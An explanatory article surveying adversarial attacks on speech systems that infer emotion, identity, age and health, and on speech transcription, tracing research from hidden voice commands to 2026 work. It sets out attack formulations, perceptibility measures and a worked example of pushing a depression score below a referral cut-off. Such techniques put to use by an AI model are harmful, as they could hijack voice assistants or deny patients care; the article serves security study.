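# Adversarial attacks on systems that judge emotion, identity and health from speech

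## What are paralinguistic speech systems, and what does it mean to attack one?

Computational paralinguistics is the automatic analysis of how people speak, as opposed to which words they say. Its systems use a voice recording to infer traits such as the speaker's emotion, identity, sex, age or state of health. An adversarial attack on such a system adds a small signal to the recording, computed to make the system return a wrong answer while listeners notice little or nothing. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) name speaker verification, lie detection and medical diagnosis among the uses that such attacks put at risk.

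### One sentence, several outputs

Suppose a woman leaves a three-second voicemail saying, "I'm fine, I'll be home around six." Different systems could extract quite different information from the same sound.

| Task | Possible output | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "I'm fine, I'll be home around six" | sequence of words |
| Speech emotion recognition | sad | label |
| Speaker identification | speaker 14 of 50 | label |
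| Age estimation | 43 years | number |
| Depression assessment | 12 on a questionnaire scale of 0 to 24 | number |

Only the output in the top row is a transcript. The other outputs depend mostly on pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses and timbre, and they describe properties that last for very different lengths of time. *An Introduction to Silent Paralinguistics* (Ren, Pistrosch et al., 2025) separates short-term states such as emotion and stress from long-term traits such as age and personality, with sleepiness and intoxication somewhere in between.

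A classification system picks from a fixed list of labels, while a regression system returns a value on a continuous scale. Researchers can often choose either approach for the same trait. For example, the MSP-Podcast corpus, a large collection of podcast clips described in *MATER* (2025), has labels for eight emotion categories, from angry to surprised, as well as ratings on seven-point scales for arousal (calm to active), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (weak to strong). Depression questionnaires produce a numerical score, but *ParaLBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of thirteen paralinguistic tasks, treats depression as a choice between two classes.

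Researchers score regression by the average distance between the predicted and true values. For classification, accuracy can mislead when one class dominates. One system in *ParaLBench* labelled 48.1% of clips correctly in a corpus with seven emotions. But its unweighted average recall, the mean of the accuracies for each class, was 14.3%, or one in seven, which is what a system would score by giving every clip the same label.

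Speaker recognition covers identification (working out who is speaking) and verification (checking whether a speaker is who they claim to be). Whether it counts as paralinguistic is a matter of convention. Gong and Poellabauer include it, as do Zhang and colleagues. *SUPERB* (2021), a widely used benchmark for speech models, lists "speaker" and "paralinguistics" as separate aspects of speech. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) separates these too, and gives disorders such as stuttering their own domain. The broader grouping makes more sense for studying attacks, because speaker recognisers, emotion recognisers and health classifiers take the same input, often share internal parts, and give one answer per recording.

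### From waveform to a single answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the amplitude of the sound wave at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 of these samples a second, so a six-second clip contains 96,000 numbers. This list, called the waveform, keeps everything the microphone picked up at frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, half the sampling rate.

Some systems work on the waveform directly, but many first convert it into features, and each kind of feature discards some information. To make a log-Mel spectrogram, software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. It then pools these energies into bands that grow wider towards the high frequencies, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm. The result keeps loudness, rhythm and the broad distribution of energy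 over time, but loses the phase (where each component wave stood in its cycle) and fine detail within the wide upper bands. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, built their emotion recogniser on such spectrograms. They warn against treating them as ordinary images, because most entries lie close to zero and a single sound source spreads over scattered parts of the spectrogram instead of filling one patch.

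Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, compress the signal further, reducing a frame of 160 to 320 samples to between 13 and 39 numbers. They describe the smooth outline of each frame's spectrum, which reflects the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, and drop most of the closely spaced harmonics that carry pitch. Gong and Poellabauer played ten listeners speech rebuilt from MFCCs, with no attack added. The listeners identified the emotion correctly 84% of the time and the speaker's sex 58% of the time, which is close to chance, and they accepted 6% of the clips as natural speech. Rebuilding a waveform also degrades the speech, so these figures probably overstate how much information MFCCs discard, but they clearly discard a good deal of the voice.

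Another approach summarises the whole clip. Software measures pitch, loudness and similar features frame by frame, then computes statistics, sometimes thousands, such as the mean and variance of each feature. This keeps the overall level and variability of the voice but loses the order of events, so a voice that rises in pitch and one that falls can have the same mean and variance.

The encoder, a neural network, then turns the waveform or the features into a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound. Current systems often use a large self-supervised encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, which its developers pre-train on unlabelled speech and others adapt to a task. According to Ren and colleagues, the representations these encoders learn match or beat older hand-designed features but are very hard to interpret.

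The encoder produces many vectors, but the task calls for one answer. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) tests encoders on fifteen tasks without changing the encoders, and it uses their vectors differently for transcription and speaker identification. For transcription, a further network reads the vectors in order and learns to align them with letters, so a longer recording yields a longer output. For speaker identification, the system averages all the vectors over time and passes the average through a single linear layer, which scores every known speaker. The system then chooses the speaker with the highest score. This final step does not record when in the clip each piece of evidence occurred.

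### What counts as an adversarial example

Write the recording as x, a list of n numbers, and the system as a function f that assigns it one of k labels. Gong and Poellabauer state the attacker's problem as a search for a perturbation η, another list of n numbers, that satisfies:

minimise ‖η‖ subject to f(x + η) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖η‖ is the size of the perturbation. An attack also requires that listeners judge x + η as they judged x, which the formula omits. Without that condition, an actor who rerecords a calm sentence in a furious voice would count as an attacker, even though a system that labels the new recording "angry" is correct. Because human listeners can't be part of the optimisation, a small ‖η‖ is used as a substitute for their judgement, and how well it works has to be tested experimentally.

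In practice many attackers turn the problem round. They fix a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and look for the one within that limit that does the most harm. The usual limit is on the max-norm, the largest change to any single sample:

‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

If the waveform runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, an attack may change all 96,000 samples at once, but each by no more than 2% of the full range. The fast gradient sign method, a simple and widely used attack, changes every sample by the full 2%.

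An attack on a regression model needs a slightly different definition, because almost any noise will change the output, for example by shifting an age estimate from 43.0 to 43.1. The attacker has to choose a margin τ, such as ten years, and require |f(x + η) − f(x)| ≥ τ. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes attacks of this kind, in which perturbations shift the scores of a model that rates speech quality.

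Adversarial perturbations differ from ordinary noise more in direction than in size. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compared the two at the same max-norm. The crafted signal succeeded on 65% of recordings, while random noise succeeded on far fewer. A system can therefore cope well with traffic noise and hiss and still fail against a much fainter crafted signal.

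### What the attacker knows and wants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has published standard terms for these attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each sample of the recording affects the output. Few real attackers have this much access, but researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker.

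In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Some attackers can send the model recordings and see its outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to a recording and see which ones move the scores in the desired direction. If the outputs contain only the final label, the attacker has to search for the point where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure comes from research on classifiers in general, not speech specifically. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

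An attacker can also build an attack without querying the target. They train a stand-in model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the resulting recordings on the real system. Success depends on transferability, the extent to which a perturbation made against one model also fools another. A universal perturbation, by contrast, is a single fixed signal that fools the system on many different recordings, so the attacker can prepare it before the victim speaks.

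Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong label, such as happy, angry or neutral for a sad voicemail. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output, such as "happy" or the identity of a particular account holder. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label. All of these attacks alter the recording that a trained system receives, whereas backdoor attacks begin with tampering with the training data.

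### How small is small?

The max-norm is easy to enforce but ignores the speech around the perturbation. The signal-to-noise ratio takes the speech into account. *SirenAttack* (2019), a study of attacks on several kinds of audio system, gives the usual formula, with P for average power (the mean of the squared samples):

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (P of the speech / P of the perturbation)

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation, so a higher ratio means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. If a recording's samples have a root-mean-square value of 0.1 and a perturbation moves every sample up or down by 0.002, the powers are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.002² = 0.000004. Their ratio is 2,500, or about 34 decibels (ten times its base-10 logarithm). If the speaker talks more softly and the root-mean-square value falls to 0.02, the same perturbation,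 with the same max-norm, gives a ratio of 100, or only 20 decibels.

*SirenAttack* cites a recording-industry guideline under which noise is imperceptible only if the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 20 decibels. But no single threshold can settle whether noise is audible, because the ratio averages over the whole clip, while the ear misses a faint sound close in time and pitch to a loud one and easily catches the same sound in a pause. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The rank correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and the volunteers' similarity ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The best existing measure they tried reached 0.44 on a second test, in which volunteers chose the closer of two altered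 versions. Some of the alterations were changes of speed or pitch, which a sample-by-sample comparison can't meaningfully assess. The correlation may well be better for faint noise added to speech, but a quoted decibel figure is still weak evidence of what a listener would hear.

Perceptual quality scores are meant to improve on the signal-to-noise ratio by predicting how listeners would judge a recording. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports two of them alongside that ratio: POLQA, which predicts how people would rate the sound quality, and ESTOI, which predicts how intelligible the speech is. Neither measures whether the speaker still sounds sad or like herself. When a neural network produces the quality score, as in the 2022 study of quality ratings, an attacker can manipulate the score too.

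That leaves listening tests, whose results depend heavily on what listeners are asked. In a same-or-different test, people hear two clips and say whether they differ. The 2022 study gave 35 participants 30 pairs each, nine of them identical, which guards against people who report differences out of politeness or suspicion. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence for speech recognisers, uses a graded test in which listeners rate altered versions against the clean original, and a deliberately noisier clip anchors the low end of the scale.

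Papers on attacks tend to conflate "inaudible" with "audible but unsuspicious." An attack is inaudible if listeners cannot tell the attacked recording from the original. It is audible but unsuspicious if they hear something, take it for a poor line or a passing car, and still hear the same person in the same mood. The first claim is much harder to justify. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports that 83% of evaluators heard noise in examples built to be both imperceptible and robust, against 6% for clean audio. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, reserves "inaudible" for signals that exploit the limits of human hearing, such as frequencies above 20,000 hertz, which a file sampled 16,000 times a second cannot contain.

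For many attacks the weaker claim is enough. *SirenAttack* accepts examples below 20 decibels as long as the noise does not disturb what people perceive. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of speaker recognition, found that listeners gave better ratings to speech with environmental sounds than to speech with noise, which suggests that an attacker may do better to disguise a perturbation than to shrink it. How much disguise is needed depends on the setting, since hiss that goes unnoticed on a phone call would stand out in a recording from a quiet clinic. Gong and Poellabauer describe their perturbations as sounding like "normal" noise. They asked listeners about sex, emotion and naturalness, not about whether anything had been added, so their test addresses only the weaker claim.

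## Why did research on attacks begin with speech transcription?

The earliest attacks on speech systems were loud and strange, and nobody would have mistaken them for untouched recordings. They were meant to make a phone carry out a command that its owner could not understand. Within three years, researchers were producing ordinary-sounding speech that a recogniser transcribed as any sentence they chose.

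### From hidden commands to hidden sentences

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues reduced spoken commands such as "OK Google" to MFCCs with deliberately coarse settings, then rebuilt a waveform from the result. (The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for its wake-up phrase.) The rebuilt sound kept what a recogniser needs but lost much of what listeners use to understand speech. Every mangled command in the final selection worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the plain "OK Google" perfectly, but the typical transcription of the mangled version was entirely wrong. Two of the researchers had each listened to about 500 candidates to choose the best, so the experiment shows that such sounds exist but gives little indication of how often the method produces one.

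In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the attack from about three metres away, with recorded background noise. Phones acted on 60% of the mangled commands and 85% of the normal ones, while human listeners understood 41% of the mangled commands and 81% of the normal ones. Results varied by phrase. Phones recognised the mangled "OK Google" 95% of the time and listeners only 22% of the time, but 94% of listeners understood the mangled "call 911", so that phrase was useless as a hidden command.

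The same team also built a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. They computed a sound from scratch to match the target phrase's sequence of speech sounds, making each one much shorter than a human speaker would. Sphinx recognised one such command 82 of the 100 times it was played through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. Listeners made 377 attempts to write down the white-box commands, and one captured the meaning. A single command took 32 hours of computation and recording to produce.

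Gong and Poellabauer point out that these noises are not strictly adversarial examples, because they don't resemble legitimate speech. *DolphinAttack* (2017) made commands inaudible by moving them into ultrasound, but it too injects a new command instead of altering an existing recording.

In July 2017, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, altered existing speech and described the result as the first successful attack on a deep-learning speech recogniser. They had to get round a mathematical obstacle. The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. That number moves in jumps, so it gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Earlier methods followed the gradient of the model's training loss instead, and hoped that the errors would rise with it. Houdini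 multiplies the true error by a smooth factor:

loss = P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] × ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here g is the score that the network gives a transcript, y is the correct transcript, ŷ is the transcript the network produces, ℓ is the word error rate, and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The probability changes smoothly with the recording, so the attacker can compute a gradient, and ℓ makes the objective depend on the word errors the attacker wants to cause. At the smallest perturbation limit tested, attacking this objective produced 2.3 times the word error rate of attacking the training loss.

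In a listening test, about 100 people could tell altered clips from the originals only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers played clips to Google's voice application on a phone, "Her bearing was graceful and animated" became "Mary was grateful then admitted". They reported a few such examples but no success rate. Houdini could make a transcript badly wrong but could not make the model produce a chosen sentence. The model's output moved towards the chosen sentence only when that sentence sounded like the original.

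Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction in January 2018. Their target was DeepSpeech, a recogniser that Mozilla had released openly. Starting from a recording x and a target sentence t, they searched for a perturbation δ that solves:

minimise |δ|² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ below a cap

L is DeepSpeech's training loss, which is small when the network assigns t a high probability, and c sets the weight of L relative to the size of δ. Each time the search succeeded, the researchers lowered the cap and searched again, until they found no solution. They tried ten target sentences on each of 100 recordings, and the network transcribed the target exactly every time. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, or just under 3% of its amplitude.

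Their abstract describes the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original. This refers to the signal, since they invited readers to listen but reported no listening test. The figure may come from a difference of 31 decibels, which corresponds to 0.08% of the power. They could also make a clip transcribe as 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output, but this took a much louder perturbation, 18 decibels below the speech. The attack could make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and speech as silence. A large limitation was that none of the examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

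In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (August 2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues tried to hide the perturbation from listeners. They used the model of hearing that MP3 compression relies on to discard inaudible sounds, and put the perturbation in the parts of the signal that listeners would miss. They also worked out where in the recording the target sentence would fit with the least change. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases against Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, and took under two minutes to compute for a ten-second file. Listeners transcribed the original words as accurately as they did without the perturbation, and none heard the hidden ones. Here too, the researchers fed the audio directly to the recogniser as a file.

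### Why transcription drew the attackers

One reason, stated in the early papers, is that a transcript can make a device act. Vaidya and colleagues list what an attacker could do with a hidden command, such as opening a web page that installs malware, texting the attacker's premium-rate number, or switching every phone in a building to airplane mode. Voice assistants in 2015 did not check who was speaking, and a single broadcast could reach millions of devices. In their conference slides, Carlini and colleagues gave "Okay google, pay John $100" as a possible future command. Schönherr and colleagues mention a real accident in which a television advert triggered a purchase command on Amazon's devices. By contrast, labelling a voicemail "happy" instead of "sad" has no effect unless someone has built a process that acts on the label.

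Carlini and Wagner also remark that speech recognition is the most common use of audio, which would be reason enough for many researchers.

Open models and shared datasets also helped. Sphinx, DeepSpeech and Kaldi were all openly available, which made white-box attacks on them possible. Schönherr and colleagues say they chose Kaldi because it was popular and accessible. They also partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi, so a free toolkit could stand in for a commercial product. Data was also plentiful. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) lists LibriSpeech, with about 1,000 hours of read English, and Common Voice, which had grown to 13,905 recorded hours. Cisse and colleagues used LibriSpeech, and Carlini and Wagner used Common Voice. The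 sources do not say that these resources steered the whole field towards transcription, but it is a plausible inference.

Attacks on transcription may also have come first because they are easier to verify, though this too is an inference. Checking whether "sad" became "happy" takes less work than comparing two sentences, but it is harder to check that people still judge the emotion in a recording as before. For transcription, listeners can write down the words they hear, and a researcher can compare the result with a script. People often disagree about whether a voice sounds sad even before anyone has altered it, so a changed label is weaker evidence that the machine made the mistake.

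The publication venues suggest that research on attacks began with speech transcription because security researchers started it. *Cocaine Noodles* and *Hidden Voice Commands* appeared at computer security meetings, and security researchers would naturally start from a device that takes spoken commands. Gong and Poellabauer found that attention to the threat was missing among paralinguistics researchers. The usual explanation, that few paralinguistic products existed to attack, has the least support. None of the early attack papers offers it, and Gong and Poellabauer describe paralinguistics as fast becoming mainstream, with many cloud-based and security-sensitive uses.

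Researchers began with transcription even though it was the harder problem, which suggests that the stakes mattered more than technical convenience. Attack methods from image research carry over fairly directly to a system that outputs a label. Cisse and colleagues had to devise a new loss function for transcripts, and they still found targeted attacks harder on speech than on the image systems they tried. The difficulty may even have attracted researchers, since Carlini and Wagner quote Cisse and colleagues' remark about it when they introduce their own attack.

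### Did every earlier attack target transcription?

Gong and Poellabauer claim that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier attacks on speech systems targeted speech recognition, and that theirs was the first on computational paralinguistics. Whether this is true depends on whether one dates their work from the preprint they posted in November 2017 or from the published workshop paper of December 2018, which contains the claim.

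*Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples*, by Kreuk and colleagues, is the main rival to Gong and Poellabauer's claim to be first. A later attack paper, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), cites it with a preprint number from January 2018. Gong and Poellabauer were therefore about two months earlier, and their claim to be first holds. Their broader claim was out of date by the time of the workshop, because they count speaker verification as paralinguistic and Kreuk's preprint had been public for eleven months. Joseph Keshet worked on both Houdini and the speaker verification attack, so at least one researcher moved from attacking transcription to attacking speaker verification within half a year.

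*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2017) is a less obvious complication because its subtitle says "Against Automatic Speech Recognition", but it attacked a classifier that assigns a short recording to one of a fixed set of spoken commands and does not transcribe free speech. The paper was presented at a workshop in December 2017 and posted as a preprint the following month. Its black-box attack produced the intended command 87% of the time by changing only the least significant bits of some samples, and the paper reports that the noise did not change what 89% of listeners heard.

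Alzantot and colleagues' subtitle is partly justified, because the labels are words. But their problem had the same form as an attack on an emotion recogniser, in which each recording gets one label from a short list. Later writers who cite the 87% as a transcription result compare it with Carlini and Wagner's 100%, although making a system pick one label from a list is a very different task from making it output an exact sentence.

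Transcription also had only a short head start if we count just the attacks that alter existing speech. Houdini preceded Gong and Poellabauer by four months, and Carlini and Wagner, whose attack became a standard reference, cite the Gong and Poellabauer preprint as earlier work. Counting from the hidden commands of 2015, transcription led by more than two years. It stood out for the amount of research that followed.

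### How attention is divided in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, research on transcription had overcome the main limitations of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which required computing a new perturbation for each recording, aligning it sample by sample with the speech, and feeding the file directly to the model. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) compute a single sound, about one second long, that plays before the victim speaks and works whatever the victim then says. They simulate loudspeakers, echoes and background noise so that the sound still works when played in a real room, and they shape it to resemble a notification tone, a car horn or the hum of ventilation.

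Liu and colleagues tested this on 13 open speech recognition models. Attacks that inserted a chosen phrase before the victim's words succeeded 97.6% of the time with digital files and 91.5% over the air. Attacks that replaced the whole transcript succeeded 93.4% and 89.5% of the time, respectively. A third kind, meant only to cause errors, raised the word error rate to 1.18. That is more errors than there were words, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. The false text also carried through to voice assistants and note-taking software that relied on the transcript. Attacks on transcription can therefore work outside a computer, contrary to an old objection, though success on open models does not guarantee success against a closed commercial recogniser.

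Other work from the same year shows how much effort still goes into transcripts. A rough count can start from six attack papers of 2026, sorted by the output that each sets out to corrupt or uses to measure the damage. Five concern transcription:

- *GhostPrefix*.
- Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, who use a language model to guess a speaker's next words and prepare the perturbation in advance, which raised one recogniser's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%.
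- *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), which looks for adversarial speech among the outputs of voice conversion.
- *GhostWord* (2026), a backdoor attack.
- *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), an attack on the components that turn speech into discrete units for other models, with tests on recognisers such as Whisper.

The sixth, *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), is about emotion. These six papers are a convenience sample, so the five-to-one split is an illustration, not an estimate of the true ratio.

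Speaker recognition has largely caught up with transcription in surveys of attacks. It has had its own survey of attacks and defences since 2022, the year Huynh and colleagues published theirs on transcription, and *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* followed in 2025. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) cites attacks on both kinds of system. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar machines, sorts the targets of attacks on machine hearing into speech recognisers and speaker verifiers. Robots take spoken orders and may need to know who is giving them, so a survey of robots would tend to favour those two. Even so, its categories fit the other evidence that the imbalance has narrowed for systems that identify a speaker but persists for those that judge the speaker's emotion or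 health.

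## How does attacking a label or a score differ from attacking a transcript?

Attacking a label or a score is usually simpler than attacking a transcript, because the attacker has to change a single answer rather than produce a sequence of characters. These attacks are harder to study, however, because people agree much more readily about the words in a recording than about how sad the speaker sounds.

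### A sentence has to come out in order

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, cuts a recording into 50 frames a second. For each frame it gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a "blank" symbol. The training data does not show which frames belong to which letter, so its developers used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that considers every way of spreading a sentence over the frames. Each of these ways is an alignment. To turn an alignment into text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Over three frames, the word "hi" has five alignments (a dash stands for the blank):

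h h i, h i i, h i –, h – i, – h i

The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a sentence is the sum over all its alignments. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

L(x, t) = −log Σ ∏ pᵢ(πᵢ)

The sum runs over every alignment π of the target sentence t, the product runs over the frames i, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of the symbol πᵢ in frame i. A ten-character phrase with no doubled letters has about 4 × 10²¹ alignments in a two-second clip, but dynamic programming reuses partial results to compute the sum without listing them all.

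An attacker targeting a transcript has to get every character right and in order. Carlini and Wagner counted only exact matches, and *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) applies the same rule to universal perturbations. Longer targets also need more perturbation, roughly 0.1 decibels for each extra character.

The CTC loss makes the attack louder than it needs to be. If the network already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", minimising the loss keeps strengthening the A, B and C even though only the last letter has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore kept the alignment from their first search and ran a second, in which a character stopped contributing to the loss once it scored higher than the alternatives. This made the average perturbation 7 decibels quieter, moving it from 31 to 38 decibels below the speech. But the quieter examples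 worked reliably only against a decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares many candidate sentences often returned something close to the target but not identical to it.

### One answer out of k

A classifier gives the whole recording one probability for each of its k labels. An attacker who wants label t can minimise:

ℓ(x, t) = max(p* − pₜ, 0)

Here pₜ is the probability of the chosen label and p* is the highest probability among the other labels. The loss reaches zero when pₜ equals p*, and the chosen label becomes the most probable once pₜ exceeds p*. The attack needs no sum over alignments and no separate decoding step. An untargeted attack is even simpler.

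The attacker also has far fewer wrong answers to choose between. Letters and spaces can form about 200 trillion different ten-character strings, while an emotion recogniser may have only four labels. An attack that only makes the emotion recogniser pick at random among the three wrong labels will still produce the attacker's chosen label a third of the time. Random errors in a speech recogniser would practically never produce a chosen sentence.

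Timing also matters less in an attack on a label or a score. Many classifiers average their internal vectors over the whole clip, so small pushes in the same direction add up wherever they occur. To change a transcript, the attacker has to push different frames towards different characters.

In untargeted attacks, labels are easier to attack than transcripts only if we count just the errors that somebody would want to cause. Under the formal condition f(x + η) ≠ f(x), a transcript is easier to change than a label, because changing one letter is enough. But an error such as "test sentense" for "test sentence", Carlini and Wagner's example, is of little use to an attacker, whereas a wrong label replaces the system's whole answer.

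Labels are not easy to attack in every system. A speaker identifier may choose among thousands of people. A sound that covers a tenth of the clip can ruin the transcription of the words it overlaps, but it shifts an average over the whole clip only a little. Some recurrent networks that take the raw waveform as input also give the attacker almost no usable gradient.

Published success rates don't show how large the difference is. Carlini and Wagner reached their exact target transcript every time, so no attack on labels could have a higher success rate. A label attack could only do better by using a quieter perturbation or less computation. Emotion recognisers also make many mistakes on clean speech. If one mislabels 40% of clips before an attack, a 70% error rate afterwards overstates the attack's effect. A fair test would give the same encoder a transcription output and an emotion output,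 attack both under the same limit, and count only the clips that the system got right beforehand.

### What is the true label?

To show that an attack caused a model to make a mistake, a researcher has to show that the right answer stayed the same. For emotion, the right answer is a summary of opinions, because corpora usually combine the judgments of several annotators who disagree, by majority vote or averaging.

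Suppose 60% of listeners would call a voicemail sad and 40% would call it neutral. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would label it sad about 68% of the time, and two such panels would disagree about the same unaltered recording about 43% of the time. So if a researcher plays an attacked clip to a new panel and gets a new label, the perturbation may not have caused the change. To find out, the researcher would need many more than five listeners, and the same listeners would have to rate the clean clip too.

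Models and people also agree much better on some emotions than on others. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared several models with expert ratings and found an average rank correlation of 0.62 for teasing and 0.54 for anger, but a much lower one for quiet states such as concentration. An attack that changes the label of a "concentrating" voice may therefore change a label that was already barely reliable.

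*BERSting at the Screams* (2025), a benchmark of shouted and distant speech, says that both humans and machines find it difficult to make fine distinctions between emotions, and that many researchers therefore use ratings of valence, arousal and dominance instead. Ratings capture finer differences, but people still disagree on them. If five people rate arousal on a seven-point scale and their ratings typically vary by one point, their average is uncertain by almost half a point.

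A larger problem is that an attack may change the emotion itself. If an attacker speeds up a sad voicemail and raises its pitch, and the system then labels it "happy", listeners may well agree. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) separates noise that changes the emotion people perceive from noise that doesn't, because the choice of noise can change how robust a model appears.

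Faint additive noise is less likely than a change of pitch to change the correct answer, though the risk depends on the task. Huang and Toda (2026) point out in *Attacking UTMOS* that speech quality depends directly on low-level properties of the sound. A little hiss leaves the words and the speaker's identity intact but makes the recording worse, so a system is right to lower the quality score. Emotion probably falls between these cases, because hiss is unlikely to make a sad voice sound happy but could hide the breathiness or tremor that made it sound sad.

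Labels for age, identity and health come from facts outside the recording, such as the speaker's date of birth or her answers to a depression questionnaire, so editing the sound file doesn't change them. The correct label is therefore unambiguous, but not every successful manipulation is an adversarial example. According to *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for health assessment from speech, depression can slow a person's speech and flatten its pitch. If an attacker edits a healthy voice to have both qualities, a system that reports depression is wrong about the speaker, but a clinician who heard the same recording might make the same mistake. Such an edit is closer to forgery than to an attack on a weakness of the model. An adversarial example must therefore still leave listeners' judgement of the recording unchanged, even when that judgement doesn't define the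 correct label.

### When the output is a number

A perturbation that cuts the probability of "sad" from 0.7 to 0.6 leaves the label unchanged, but almost any perturbation moves a score, which is why an attack on regression needs a margin. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no natural margins and that attacks on it have no formal definition. Researchers have used several:

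- **The largest shift.** The attacker looks for the perturbation within a limit ε that moves the output furthest. The 2024 paper uses this version, which measures a model's sensitivity but never says when an attack has succeeded.
- **A minimum shift.** The output has to move by at least the margin τ from its clean value. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines attacks on models that process driving images in this way.
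- **A minimum distance from the truth.** *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which concerns brain signals, requires f(x + η) ≥ y + τ, where y is the true value.

The last definition is risky for systems with large errors. If a model estimates a 40-year-old speaker's age as 51, the estimate is more than ten years too high before any attack. Measuring the shift from the model's estimate on the unaltered audio avoids this problem.

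Where a decision depends on the score, the cut-off c supplies the margin that regression otherwise lacks. An attack that aims to bring a score down succeeds if:

f(x) ≥ c and f(x + η) < c

Setting a threshold on the score turns the regression model back into a classifier with two labels. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, also used a threshold when they attacked measures that grade text summaries. They counted an attack as successful when an obviously bad summary scored higher than summaries from leading systems.

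A rough calculation shows who is easiest to push across. If an attacker may change each sample by at most ε, the best strategy for a small perturbation is to move every sample by the full ε in whichever direction helps. The score then moves by about ε multiplied by the model's total sensitivity, so the smallest limit that works is approximately:

ε ≈ |f(x) − c| / Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

If the model is equally sensitive in both cases, moving a score of 11 below a cut-off of 10 takes about a fifth of the perturbation needed for a score of 15. The denominator sums over every sample in the recording, which helps explain how tiny changes to each sample can together have a large effect. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) attributes attacks on regression to numerical instability, meaning that the output differs greatly between neighbouring inputs. This corresponds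 to a large denominator in the formula.

### A referral lost by 1.3 points

The PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, asks how often a person has had each of eight symptoms over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a total of 10 or more conventionally counts as a positive screen. Suppose a clinic uses software to estimate the total from a recorded interview and refers everyone at or above 10. The software would give one patient 11.2, but a perturbation lowers the estimate to 9.9, so the patient gets no referral.

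The shift of 1.3 points is well within the normal error of such software. In *SIGMA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the PHQ-8 total from the text, audio and video of an interview. Its average error on 56 test participants was 3.30 points, lower than that of any published system they compared it with. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reports errors of 3.55 to 3.85 points for strong text-only systems.

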